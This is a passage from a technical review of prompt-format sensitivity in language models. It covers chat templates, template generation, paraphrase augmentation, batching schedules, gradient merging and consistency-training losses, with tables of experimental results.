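Looking for inconsistent questions may not be worth the trouble. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, converting a random 30% of the questions raised the share solved in all four formats from 6.7% to 13.0%, close to the 13.4% from converting all of them. Choosing the inconsistent questions instead gave 11.9%.

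Of the questions that GLM4-9B could solve in at least one format, it solved only 21% in all four even after full conversion, up from 16%. Sensitivity to format only partly explains this. The formats are not equally hard, because a list of options can help a model find an answer that it would not have produced on its own. Some rewrites were also faulty, since human annotators judged that the answer was preserved in only 92% of their ratings.

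Model size mattered more than tuning. The 32-billion-parameter GLM4 scored 29% on the same ratio before this tuning and 33% after full conversion.

The test used the same four formats as the tuning, so the gains may come from practice on each format. Showing that variety makes a model less dependent on format in general would require leaving one format out of tuning and testing on it. The closest outside check is BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Full conversion raised GLM4-9B's scores on it by only 0.1 to 1.2 points, and tuning on multiple choice alone did better than full conversion on the multiple-choice and true-or-false tasks.

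### Chat markers

A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, just as a base model does with text. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* describes how software turns the messages into that sequence by inserting control tokens that show who is speaking and where each message starts and ends. The chat template is the rule for inserting these tokens.

A chat template differs from the prompt templates discussed so far. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, explains that a system prompt, which is the developer's standing instruction to the model, is content, while the chat template determines how that content is encoded.

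Suppose a user asks gpt-oss, a family of open models from OpenAI, for the sum of 2 and 2. The software writes a marker that opens a message, the word "user", a marker that opens the text, the question, and a marker that closes the message. It then opens another message with the word "assistant", and the model continues from there. Without the opening of the assistant message, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

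Developers deliberately use one fixed arrangement of chat markers so that the model learns where its reply begins and ends and the software can detect when to stop it. The markers can also carry information that should be unambiguous. In gpt-oss, they separate the model's reasoning, final answer and tool requests. They also identify the source of each message, which matters because the model is supposed to follow the developer over the user when the two conflict. Varying the markers would make them less reliable without any benefit, since users don't write them. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss "will not work correctly" without its format.

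Each developer can choose a different chat format. Mistral-7B-Instruct encloses the user's message in a pair of instruction markers, while Zephyr-7B, which comes from the same base model, puts a speaker label before each message. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records that different model families use entirely different tokens for the same role.

Removing the chat markers lowered scores in some measurements and raised them in others. *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024), an outside contributor's article on Hugging Face's website, compared seven open chat models with and without their chat templates on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable constraints such as word limits. All seven did better with the template, and Zephyr-7B gained the most, at 39%. The 95% confidence intervals were about 3 to 4 points either way. Part of the gain could come from a short system message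 that some models received along with the template.

On other tasks, the chat template lowered accuracy instead. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), six models answered 200 mathematics questions after one worked example, and all six were less accurate with the template. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024) tested models on giving short answers based on retrieved documents. With the template, the models wrote long replies despite being told to keep them short, and Llama 2 barely reached 3% accuracy under one instruction. The models were more accurate without the template, but Llama 3 then produced random text when the prompt contained fewer than four documents.

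*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) also found that models were generally worse at finding a fact planted in a long text when the template was used. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a set of French and English models, found that the template sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and reports the better score for each model and task. Taking the better of two scores shows each model at its best, but it biases every score upwards.

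A plausible explanation is that the markers partly switch a model into behaving like an assistant and following instructions, often at length. Without them, the model falls back towards continuing text, which suits a prompt that already contains a worked example and needs only a short answer. The results in *As a Language Model* (2026) fit this account. Adding or removing the template changed how models spoke about themselves, and changing their internal activations directly had the same effect.

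These experiments compare the right markers with none. Evidence about wrong markers is mostly practical advice without measurements. According to Raschka, a model given the wrong markers may repeat the user's words, write both sides of the conversation, ignore the system message or stop in the wrong place. He adds that it can still answer a simple request under the wrong format, so a developer may not notice the mistake. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns of "cascading generation issues" and, at the least, worse tool use.

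Later training can also break the link between chat markers and behaviour. *The Future of Facts* (2026) taught instruction-tuned models new facts by training them on plain sentences. Training without the chat template strongly degraded the models' ability to follow instructions. The researchers then formatted every sentence as a user message.

Models come to depend on chat markers for much the same reason they overfit to templates. Every tuning example contains the same arrangement of markers, so the model never learns what to do without it. This is a smaller problem in practice because software developers control the markers. An open model usually comes with its chat template, which a standard function applies, and providers of hosted models apply the template on their servers. OpenAI also publishes a test for companies that run gpt-oss. A correct setup should produce no invalid requests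 and pass over 90% of the checks on tool use.

Mistakes still occur, for example when one program adds a start token that another has already added. A developer can find such an error by printing the tokens and fix it for every user at once. No simple rule can convert every wording of a request into one standard wording, because a program would first have to work out what the user meant. A second language model could do the conversion, as GPT-3.5 did for Liang and colleagues, but it could change the request.

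### Questions about images

In *Template Matters*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that generates templates for multiple-choice questions about images. It starts from 24 sentence patterns for the question and 14 for the answer options, and fills slots in each pattern with synonyms, which produces far more templates than the ten per dataset used for FLAN. One pattern asks the model to "give", "provide" or "offer" an answer. A pattern with four slots and three choices for each would give 81 templates.

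The program can produce about 15,000 question templates and 249,000 option templates, or about 3.7 billion pairs. The first version of the paper gives the total as 39 billion, apparently a misplaced decimal point, since the *Template Matters* abstract listed by the ICLR conference gives 3.9 billion. Most of these templates differ from many others by only a synonym or two, so the total greatly overstates their variety.

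Wang, Song and colleagues tested eight open models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. They put every question into three common templates and 100 generated ones. The largest gap between the best and worst generated template was 29 points, for InternVL-Chat-1.5 on MMBench. Across the common templates, that model's score on MMBench varied by only 7 points. The average gap across all 40 model-benchmark combinations was 17 points.

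Much of this could be chance, as in the earlier calculation for CB. With 100 questions and an average accuracy of 78%, the expected gap between the best and worst of 100 equally good templates is about 21 points if errors are independent, and about 15 if half of the variation comes from some questions being harder than others under every template. InternVL's 29-point gap is larger than both figures, but the average gap is not clearly larger than chance would produce.

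Answers to individual questions must still have changed with the template, or there would be no gap. The experiment is therefore better evidence that answers are unstable than that some templates are better than others. It also doesn't confirm Wang, Song and colleagues' suggestion that common templates hide a special weakness, because the gap among three templates will nearly always be smaller than the gap among 100.

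Their tuning experiment is more informative. They used generated templates to rewrite the instructions in the 665,000 examples normally used to tune LLaVA-1.5, then tuned versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the rewritten data. They compared these models with ones tuned on the original data. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Model | Test templates | Original tuning data | Data with generated templates |
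|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 3 common ones | 49.6 | 54.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 100 used in tuning | 48.7 | 53.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 25 new ones, written by hand | 48.6 | 54.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 3 common ones | 54.1 | 53.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 100 used in tuning | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 25 new ones, written by hand | 53.8 | 56.4 |

The smaller model gained 6.0 points on the handwritten templates, which the generator could not have produced, and 5.2 points on templates from its own tuning data. If the gains had come from practice on particular wordings, they would have been larger on the tuning templates. Both models saw the same number of examples, so this result fairly directly supports the claim that narrow templates cause part of the sensitivity.

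The gap between the best and worst handwritten templates also fell by about half for the smaller model. The exact reduction is uncertain because one reported gap is 2.55 points, which is impossible when every accuracy is a whole number out of 100.

The evidence for the larger model is weak. The model gained 2.6 points on the handwritten templates and lost 0.5 on the common ones, but with only 500 questions in total, differences this small could easily be chance.

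Wang, Song and colleagues also varied the number of templates from 100 to 15,000 while keeping the same 665,000 examples. The 7-billion-parameter model did best with 5,000 templates (about 133 examples each), and the 13-billion-parameter model with 100 (about 6,650 each). They conclude that stronger models need fewer templates for the same amount of data. This conclusion rests on two model sizes and one training run for each setting, though it is plausible because a better model should already recognize more paraphrases. The best number of templates also differed between benchmarks, and on some a poorly chosen number made the tuned model worse than the original.

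The larger model gained nothing from more than 100 templates, which agrees with the diminishing returns in Sadrieh's experiments on text. But Wang, Song and colleagues did not try fewer than 100, so ten well-chosen templates might have worked just as well.

### When to vary the format and when to fix it

The choice depends mainly on who writes the part of the prompt that varies. Users write their own requests, whether about text or images, and developers can't make them all use the same words, so varied tuning data is the natural remedy. This data also takes little work to produce for image questions, because rewriting the instructions required no new pictures or answers.

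Whether to use one answer format or several depends on how the model will be used. A shop that sorts customer emails needs one of three words that its software can read, so it should ask for the answer the same way every time. A general assistant can't control the format, because one user will ask it to confirm a claim and another will ask an open question about the same fact. For that model, converting part of the tuning data into several formats seems worthwhile, although the benefit on formats outside the tuning data is unproven. Varied data may also fail to help when only the layout changes, as it did in Seleznyov and colleagues' experiments with spacing and option labels.

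A fixed format causes problems when developers use a model outside the software it was built for. A developer who switches to another model family has to switch chat templates too, and one who trains the model further has to keep the old template or risk losing the model's ability to follow instructions.

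## How does paraphrase augmentation work, and how much does it gain?

Paraphrase augmentation adds reworded versions of the tuning instructions and leaves the target answers unchanged. In a 2026 comparison on four models, it raised average Rouge-L on held-out tasks by about 3 points over tuning with one template per dataset. The score on each dataset's worst template rose by 5 to 8 points on average. The small models gained most, and one of the two larger models scored lower on its worst templates after augmentation.

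### Writing and filtering the rewordings

Rewordings can come from people, from a commercial language model or from a model trained to paraphrase. People wrote T0's templates, which Sadrieh and Štefánik reused for their comparison. *PAFT* (2025), short for prompt-agnostic fine-tuning, uses synthetic prompts, which Sadrieh says come from a commercial model. RIFF (2024) trains its own paraphraser, and GANPrompt (2024) trains a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce examples that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

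Some rewordings change the task or the answer, no matter who writes them. Suppose the shop from the earlier example wants variants of "Which department should handle this?", and the target answers are "billing", "delivery" and "returns". The candidate rewordings below are invented.

| Candidate | Keep it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who should deal with this email: billing, delivery or returns? | yes | The question and the answers are the same. |
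| What is the customer unhappy about? | no | The task has changed, and the answer might be "a late parcel". |
| Is this one for the billing team? | no | The answer is now "yes" or "no". |
| Give this email its correct code. | no | The model can't know which codes exist. |

Sadrieh's hand filtering reduced the templates for the 48 tuning datasets from 405 to 304. Methods that compare a model's answers across wordings require the smaller shared-answer collection, which has 202 templates for 38 datasets.

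Checking thousands of machine-written paraphrases by hand is impractical, so a second model usually checks them. These checks miss some errors, as happened when Liu and colleagues used models to check rewritten questions. Those rewrites changed the question's format, which is harder than paraphrasing an instruction, so paraphrases may contain fewer errors.

### Tuning one task on many wordings

In *PAFT*, the developers first build a varied set of candidate prompts for the task, then tune the model on the task's examples with prompts drawn at random from that set. According to Sadrieh, the model trains on each prompt for *K* steps before switching to the next.

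PAFT's developers concluded that tuning on a fixed prompt leads to poor generalization and severe losses on unseen prompts. The overall evidence on single-template tuning doesn't support so strong a claim, since the models that Baldelli and colleagues tuned on one wording kept nearly all of their gains under new wordings.

Goksu, Yilmaz and Oguducu (2026), in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, measured the effect of augmentation on film recommendation. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 99,900 examples from a public dataset of film ratings, training it to recommend films to a user based on a list of others the user liked. Software restricted the recommendations to titles in the catalogue.

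The augmented version used 37 instruction templates, ranging from direct requests and lists of rules to very short prompts. In 3% of the examples, the instruction contained a misspelling, such as "Recomend". The layout of the user's history also varied, with films separated by commas, arrows or semicolons, or set out as a numbered list. Each example appeared once, in one wording, so the added variety didn't require more examples.

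| Measure | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Users whose held-out film appeared among the ten recommendations | 9.89% | 10.67% |
| Repeated recommendations within a list | 10.56% | 8.01% |
| Gap in the first measure between the best and worst of five test wordings | 2.18 points | 0.26 points |
| Overlap with the list from the reference wording (Jaccard index) | 0.68 | 0.75 |

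The 0.78-point gain in accuracy is uncertain. It amounts to 39 of the 4,995 test users, each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and Goksu and colleagues trained each version only once.

The gap between wordings fell by almost 90%, but the lists became only a little more stable. The Jaccard index is the number of films that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. For two lists of ten films each, an index of 0.68 means that they share about 8.1 films, and 0.75 means about 8.6. A user who rephrased the request would therefore still see one or two films change, which the stable average hides.

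The test wordings were probably close to the training ones. The five test variants included a compact prompt and a change of format, and the training templates already covered both kinds of change. The benefit could be smaller for a request in a very different style.

The format of film titles mattered more. When Goksu and colleagues used the dataset's format, as in "Matrix, The (1999)", the share of users whose film appeared in the list rose from 10.67% to 12.47%. With "The" first, 18.4% of titles in the catalogue start with the same token, which may make it harder for the model to choose between them. The titles in the training data changed as well, so the shared token may not fully explain the gain.

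### Four ways to schedule the wordings

A model trains on small groups of examples called batches. For each batch, the training software computes a gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then updates the parameters to lower the loss. Developers with several templates must choose which ones to combine in a batch. Sadrieh compared four schedules for doing this. The table shows what each would put into a batch of 40 examples for a large dataset with five templates.

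| Schedule | Different examples in the batch | Templates in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| One template throughout | 40 | 1, always the same |
| All shuffled | nearly 40 | up to 5, mixed at random |
| One template per batch | 40 | 1, which changes from batch to batch |
| All templates of an example in one batch | 8 | 5 |

The schedule with one template per batch is modelled on PAFT. It trains the model on the same 40 examples in one template after another until it has used all five. The three schedules with several templates therefore use the same training pairs and differ only in how they group them.

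Sadrieh and Štefánik tested all four on the 11 held-out datasets. The table gives the Rouge-L score with each dataset's worst template, averaged over the datasets.

| Schedule | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template | 0.210 | 0.308 | 0.519 | 0.416 |
| One template, five passes over the data | 0.242 | 0.354 | not run | not run |
| All shuffled | 0.310 | 0.406 | 0.458 | 0.485 |
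| One template per batch | 0.363 | 0.449 | 0.493 | 0.462 |
| All templates of an example in one batch | 0.379 | 0.452 | 0.464 | 0.467 |

With one template per batch, the worst-template score rose by 15.3 points for Llama 3.2 1B and 14.1 for Qwen3 0.6B. Longer training alone, tested in the run with five passes, raised it by only 3.2 points for Llama and 4.6 for Qwen, so most of the gain comes from the new wordings. The mean score over all templates rose less, by 5.5 points for Llama and 4.9 for Qwen.

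Augmentation did not help Llama 3.1 8B in the same way. Its mean score rose by less than a point under every schedule, and its worst-template score fell by 2.6 to 6.1 points. Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that the model was already strong after tuning on one template, which left little room for improvement. That could explain why the mean rose so little, but not why the worst-template score fell. The worst-template score is also noisy, since a few of the datasets have about 100 test examples or fewer.

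A developer could also skip tuning and put worked examples in the prompt. With four examples, the untuned Qwen3 8B reached a mean of 0.660, compared with 0.634 after tuning on one template and 0.668 after tuning on all templates shuffled. The other three models did much worse with worked examples than with any kind of tuning. This test favoured worked examples, because they came from the same held-out dataset as the question and included the correct answers. They also make every later request longer, whereas tuning is done only once.

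### Two recommendations from shared experiments

The 2026 comparison exists in two versions. Sadrieh's thesis, submitted in July, recommends shuffling all templates and advises against the PAFT schedule. The later paper by Sadrieh and Štefánik finds that using one template per batch most reliably improves performance on the worst templates, but it recommends either that schedule or shuffling. The two versions are not independent evidence, because they report identical rank-classification scores for the schedules and so share trained models.

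Their Rouge-L scores do differ. The table shows how many points higher one template per batch scored than all shuffled. Negative numbers favour shuffling.

| Model | Mean, thesis | Mean, paper | Worst template, thesis | Worst template, paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.8 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | −0.8 | 0.9 | −2.5 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | −1.9 | −1.5 | −1.8 | −2.3 |

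The thesis and the paper emphasize different metrics. The thesis ranks methods mainly by their mean and by how much answers vary on each example, and shuffling has the better mean on three of four models. In the paper, shuffling and using one template per batch have the same mean over the four models, 0.599, so the comparison depends on the worst templates, where one template per batch does better on three models.

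The emphasis doesn't explain why the numbers changed, most visibly for Qwen3 0.6B. One difference is that every method in the thesis was trained on the 202 templates with matching answers, while the schedules in the paper were trained on the full collection. This probably matters little, since Sadrieh and Štefánik also ran the shuffled schedule on the smaller set, and its average worst-template score changed only from 0.415 to 0.419. They did not repeat the schedule with one template per batch, which might respond differently.

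The test sets also differ, because the paper scores COPA, RTE and WiC with one more template each than the thesis does. The added templates can't account for all of the change. Adding a template can only lower a dataset's worst score or leave it unchanged, but the worst score for Llama 3.1 8B tuned on one template is higher in the paper (0.519) than in the thesis (0.495).

Chance differences between training runs probably cause the rest. When Sadrieh and Štefánik scored Llama 3.1 8B at regular intervals during tuning, its score moved between 55 and 64 out of 100 with no trend under the schedule with one template per batch, and stayed between 65 and 68 under the shuffled schedule. With fluctuations as large as the first schedule's, the final score depends on when training stops. Until someone repeats the runs several times, it is safest to treat the two schedules as about equally good. Shuffling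 is simpler and was steadier on the one model for which these scores exist.

### Do the templates' gradients conflict?

Sadrieh and Štefánik attribute the differences between schedules to conflicting gradients. If two templates push a parameter in opposite directions, their gradients partly cancel when averaged in the same batch. A batch with a single template avoids this. To measure the effect, they computed a separate gradient for each template on the same examples in the two Llama models.

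| Measure | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity between two templates' gradients | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Parameters that at least two templates push in opposite directions | 57% | 64% |
| Gradient length lost by averaging | 20% | 18% |
| Number of distinct directions (effective rank) | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The last three rows add little further evidence of conflict because they follow almost entirely from the first. As calculated earlier, averaging gradients from 5.3 templates, the mean per dataset, shortens the update by roughly a fifth if the gradients have equal length and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.54. This is close to the measured reduction.

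The 57% figure for opposite directions reflects a good deal of agreement, because five gradients with random signs would include opposite signs on 1 − 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 94%, of the parameters. If the gradient values followed a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, the gradients from five templates would include opposite signs on two thirds of the parameters. The same assumptions about length and similarity predict an effective rank of about 3.2 for five templates.

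The cancellation is also unlikely to do harm. Under these assumptions, each template's gradient consists of a part shared by all templates, which makes up 54% of its squared length, and a part specific to its wording, which makes up the other 46%. Averaging leaves the shared part intact and cuts the squared length of the specific part to 0.46 / 5.3, or about 0.09. The shared part then makes up 0.54 / 0.63, or 86%, of the averaged update's squared length. Most of what cancels depends on wording, which should suit a developer who wants a model to handle any wording.

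The scores give little support to the conflict account either. It predicts clearly worse results when all templates of an example are in one batch. In the paper, that schedule's mean was 0.596, against 0.599 for one template per batch, and on both small models it had the highest worst-template score of any schedule. In the thesis, it trailed by 1.4 points on the mean. But its batches also contain fewer different examples (8 instead of 40 in the table of schedules), which could lower the score without any conflict between wordings.

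Using one template per batch doesn't remove the conflict between templates either. If one template raises a parameter and the next lowers it, the changes cancel over two updates instead of within one. Sadrieh also used the AdamW optimizer, which bases each update on a running average of recent gradients, so it partly averages the templates anyway. Each update also combines batches from several datasets, whose gradients probably conflict more than those of two wordings of the same question.

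Neither version reports a comparison that would show whether wording is a special source of gradient conflict. One such test could split a batch written in a single template into five groups of different examples and compute the same statistics for those groups. If their gradients disagreed as much as the templates' gradients do, the conflict would be an ordinary feature of training on varied data.

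In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of contested parameters falls by about 23 percentage points from the first layers to the last. Early layers are closest to the words of the prompt, so Sadrieh suggests that the conflict starts with the surface wording and fades as the model processes the prompt's meaning. But all the templates in this measurement had the same target answer, and the last layers are closest to that answer, so the templates' gradients might agree there for this reason alone.

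### Merging gradients instead of averaging them

Sadrieh also tried to remove the conflict directly, with two methods called Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE. Both adapt techniques that researchers developed for combining separately tuned models into one. They start from a batch that contains every template of each example and compute one gradient per template. Prompt-TIES then combines the gradients in three steps:

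1. It sets the smallest 20% of the values in each template's gradient to zero.
2. For each parameter, it adds up the remaining values and takes the sign of the sum as the winning direction.
3. It averages only the values that point in the winning direction.

Suppose five templates give one parameter the values 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.6. The ordinary average is 0.1, so the parameter hardly moves. If the −0.1 is among the values set to zero, the rest add up to 0.6. Because that sum is positive, only the positive values are averaged, which gives 0.4, four times the ordinary average. Prompt-DARE differs only in the first step, where it drops a random 20% of the values and scales up the others to compensate.

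The table shows the results on held-out tasks for the two small models, in which Sadrieh tuned all parameters. The fair baseline is the schedule that puts all templates of an example in one batch, because the merging methods use the same batches.

| Model and method | Mean Rouge-L | Solvable-only local variance, Rouge-L | Solvable-only local variance, rank classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, ordinary average | 0.504 | 0.119 | 0.170 |
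| Llama 3.2 1B, Prompt-TIES | 0.500 | 0.067 | 0.151 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Prompt-DARE | 0.481 | 0.063 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, ordinary average | 0.547 | 0.111 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, Prompt-TIES | 0.541 | 0.056 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, Prompt-DARE | 0.540 | 0.056 | 0.064 |

Both methods roughly halved how much a model's Rouge-L score varied across wordings of the same question, and no schedule of ordinary batches came close. But the mean score did not improve, which is further evidence against the conflict account. If cancelled gradients had been lowering the models' scores, resolving the conflict should have raised them.

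The halving also depends on the scoring method. Under rank classification, the reduction was at most 11% for Llama and almost nothing for Qwen. The merging methods may therefore have made the models' written answers more consistent without making their preferences between answers much more stable.

Sadrieh also compared answers to the six COPA questions described earlier, on which the model tuned on shuffled templates was least consistent. The Prompt-TIES model gave the same answer under all seven templates for four of the six, though one of those answers was wrong. This comparison is biased because almost any second model would look more consistent on the first model's worst cases. A fair test would also include the six questions on which the Prompt-TIES model was least consistent.

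Most of the advantage disappeared on the two models with 8 billion parameters. Prompt-TIES lowered the local variance of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.034 to 0.026, but a consistency-training method reached 0.022, and neither merging method made much difference to Qwen3 8B. Sadrieh attributes the failure to tuning these models with LoRA adapters, which are small added matrices. Earlier work cited in the thesis found that LoRA updates from separately tuned models were not aligned, so merging them number by number mixed unrelated quantities.

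That explanation fits this case less well. Separately tuned models each have their own added matrices, whereas Prompt-TIES computes all its gradients at once for a single set of matrices, so their entries correspond. A simpler possibility is that the larger models had little variance left to remove, since theirs was already about a third of the small models'. Model size and the use of LoRA changed together in these experiments. Tuning the 1-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA would separate their effects and need far less computing power than tuning an 8-billion-parameter model in full.

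## Does training for consistent answers add anything to paraphrases?

When the correct answers are available, training a model to answer consistently adds little to training it on paraphrases. The methods' developers reported gains of a few points, mostly on familiar tasks with new wording. But in a 2026 comparison on held-out tasks, two of the methods mostly matched or trailed ordinary multi-template tuning. Consistency training is more useful when reference answers are missing, because the model can learn from the answer it gives most often.

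Paraphrase augmentation scores each wording of an example separately, and nothing in its loss compares the model's answers across wordings. Consistency training adds that comparison:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × disagreement between wordings

The weight λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes disagreement between wordings. The two terms overlap because every wording has the same target. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 1 in every wording would have no disagreement to penalize. The consistency term can therefore help only if it changes how the model reaches those answers during training, or if the consistency it teaches carries over to wordings and tasks outside the tuning data.

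### What disagreement costs

Most methods measure disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the answer probabilities *p* and *q* under two wordings:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* ln(*p* / *q*)

Its value changes if *p* and *q* swap places. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence removes this asymmetry by comparing both with their average, *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

JS(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*)

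Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under one wording, and 0.6 and 0.4 under another. The average is 0.75 and 0.25, so

KL(*p* ‖ *m*) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.072

KL(*q* ‖ *m*) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.75) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.25) ≈ 0.054

and the JS divergence is about 0.063 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The table compares this penalty with the cross-entropy when the correct answer is "yes".

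| Probability of "yes" under the two wordings | Average cross-entropy | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.063 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.368 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 2.30 | 0 |

In the last row, the model is confidently wrong under both wordings, and the penalty for disagreement is zero. Only the cross-entropy loss pushes the model towards the right answer.

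The penalty also pulls the better wording towards the worse one. In the second row, with equal weights, it cancels about half of the cross-entropy gradient for the wording at 0.9 and adds about a fifth to the gradient for the wording at 0.6.

### Aligning instructions through a soft prompt

After measuring the gap between seen and new instructions, Sun and colleagues tried to close it with a KL term. They put a trainable soft prompt in front of the input, as in ProMoT's first stage, and froze the model itself. The loss was

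loss = cross-entropy + λ Σ KL between the output probabilities for the reference instruction and for its paraphrase

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. GPT-4 paraphrased the instructions for about 1,000 sampled tasks from Alpaca's tuning data and 986 examples from Flan's. To find out which part mattered, they also trained versions without the KL term and versions in which all the model's parameters could change. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on the students' BIG-bench instructions.

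| Training on the paraphrases | Flan-T5-3B | Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 42.9 |
| All parameters, cross-entropy only | 42.3 | 42.1 |
| All parameters, with the KL term | 43.1 | 42.8 |
| Soft prompt, cross-entropy only | 52.1 | 43.0 |
| Soft prompt, with the KL term | 53.7 | 46.6 |

The full method gained 1.8 points for Flan-T5-3B and 3.7 for Alpaca-7B. Almost all of the gain came from the KL term, since a soft prompt trained on the same paraphrases without it gained at most 0.2 points. The gap between seen and new instructions on BIG-bench fell from 4.2 to 2.2 points for Flan-T5-3B and from 4.7 to 1.3 for Alpaca-7B. On MMLU, accuracy with the new instructions rose by only 0.4 points for Flan-T5-3B and 2.1 for Alpaca-7B.

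Ordinary fine-tuning on the paraphrases lowered scores, but this doesn't show that paraphrases are harmful. Flan-T5-3B also lost about 8 points on BIG-bench with instructions from its original tuning data, so the damage was general. Adjusting three billion parameters on fewer than a thousand source examples probably overwrote earlier abilities, which a soft prompt can't do.

For Flan-T5-3B, the gain came almost entirely from binary classification, which rose by 4.2 points, while question answering and multi-class classification rose by 0.3 to 0.4. Sun and colleagues argue that the method works by bringing the model's internal states for seen and new instructions closer together. The states moved closest for binary classification. But for BIG-bench question answering, they moved slightly apart and accuracy rose anyway, so distance is at best a rough predictor of accuracy gains.

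### Matching the outputs: PPCL

Voice assistants need robustness to wording because people phrase the same command in many ways. Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, studied this with fine-tuned LLaMA models. Given "wake me up at five am this week", the model has to identify the intent, setting an alarm, and the details that fill its slots, such as the time. Their method, PPCL, trains on each request together with an altered version:

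loss = λ₁ × cross-entropy on the original + λ₂ × cross-entropy on the altered version + λ₃ × JS divergence between their outputs

The altered versions contained synonyms, similar-sounding words that speech recognition confuses, or a full paraphrase. For word replacements, which keep the length the same, PPCL computes the JS divergence at each output token and averages the results. For paraphrases, it averages the probabilities over all the output tokens and then compares the averages. Averaging discards the order of the tokens, so two outputs with the same words in a different order could get no penalty.

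When requests were altered, PPCL recovered on average 59% of the lost performance in identifying intents and 69% in filling slots. It also beat plain data augmentation while using a tenth as many augmented examples. These effects are large, but the models were tested on the same tasks they were tuned on, and the test varied the user's request rather than the instruction template around it.

### Matching the internal states: CoIN

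Contrastive alignment compares internal states instead of answers. In CoIN, the method that Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, each example has a positive, which is the same input and answer under a different instruction template. It also has negatives, which use the same template with a different input and a different answer. The contrastive loss is

contrastive loss = −ln [ e^(sim(*h*, *h*⁺)/τ) / (e^(sim(*h*, *h*⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(sim(*h*, *h*⁻)/τ)) ]

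Here *h*, *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ are the model's states for the example, its positive and a negative, and sim is their cosine similarity. The temperature τ is 0.05, which magnifies small differences. If the positive has a similarity of 0.9 and the only negative has 0.8, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−0.1/0.05)), or about 0.13. If both have the same similarity, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

In the ferry example, the loss pulls together the if-question and the true-or-false wording of the same two sentences. It pushes the if-question about the ferry away from an if-question that is about other sentences and has the answer "yes". Yan and colleagues chose negatives with the same instruction because a model already keeps different tasks far apart, so negatives from other tasks taught it little.

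The contrastive loss can be much smaller than the cross-entropy, so the method multiplies it by up to 1,000 to bring it to the same size. The printed formula takes the maximum of 1,000 and the ratio of the two losses, but it should presumably take the minimum, since 1,000 is an upper bound in the text.

Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca further on 52,000 examples from 25 datasets in the FLAN collection, with each example in two wordings. They then tested it on ten language-understanding datasets whose tasks had appeared in tuning, but with instructions that had not. Its accuracy was on average 2.5% higher than that of Alpaca tuned on the same data with cross-entropy alone, and it varied less across instructions.

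The gain may be smaller for paraphrases than for other changes to an instruction. The test instructions contained typos, replaced words, random strings or rewordings in the style of speakers of six other languages. Yan and colleagues report better robustness on all four, but single out the first three as significant improvements.

### Learning from the model's own answers

All the methods above need the correct answer to every tuning example. Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, dropped this requirement. In their method, swarm distillation, the model answers an unlabelled example under two prompts, and training moves its answer probabilities under each prompt towards those under the other:

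swarm loss = average of KL(*p*ₐ ‖ *p*ᵦ) over pairs of prompts, with each prompt in both roles

After training for consistent answers, the three-billion-parameter T0 model's ensemble accuracy rose on 9 of 11 datasets, by about 10 points on RTE. Ensemble accuracy is the accuracy of the combined answers from several prompts.

A weakness of this loss is that every prompt counts equally. If four wordings lead to the right answer and one to a confident mistake, the loss pulls all five towards their average, mistake included. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *Flip-Flop Consistency*. Their method takes a vote across the *V* prompts for an example. If more than half give the same answer, *c*\*, that answer becomes the training target for all of them:

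consensus loss = −(1/*V*) Σ ln *p*(*c*\* | prompt *v*)

The method skips examples without a majority answer. The prompts that chose the majority answer most confidently form a reference group, and a KL alignment term pulls the remaining prompts towards that group's average.

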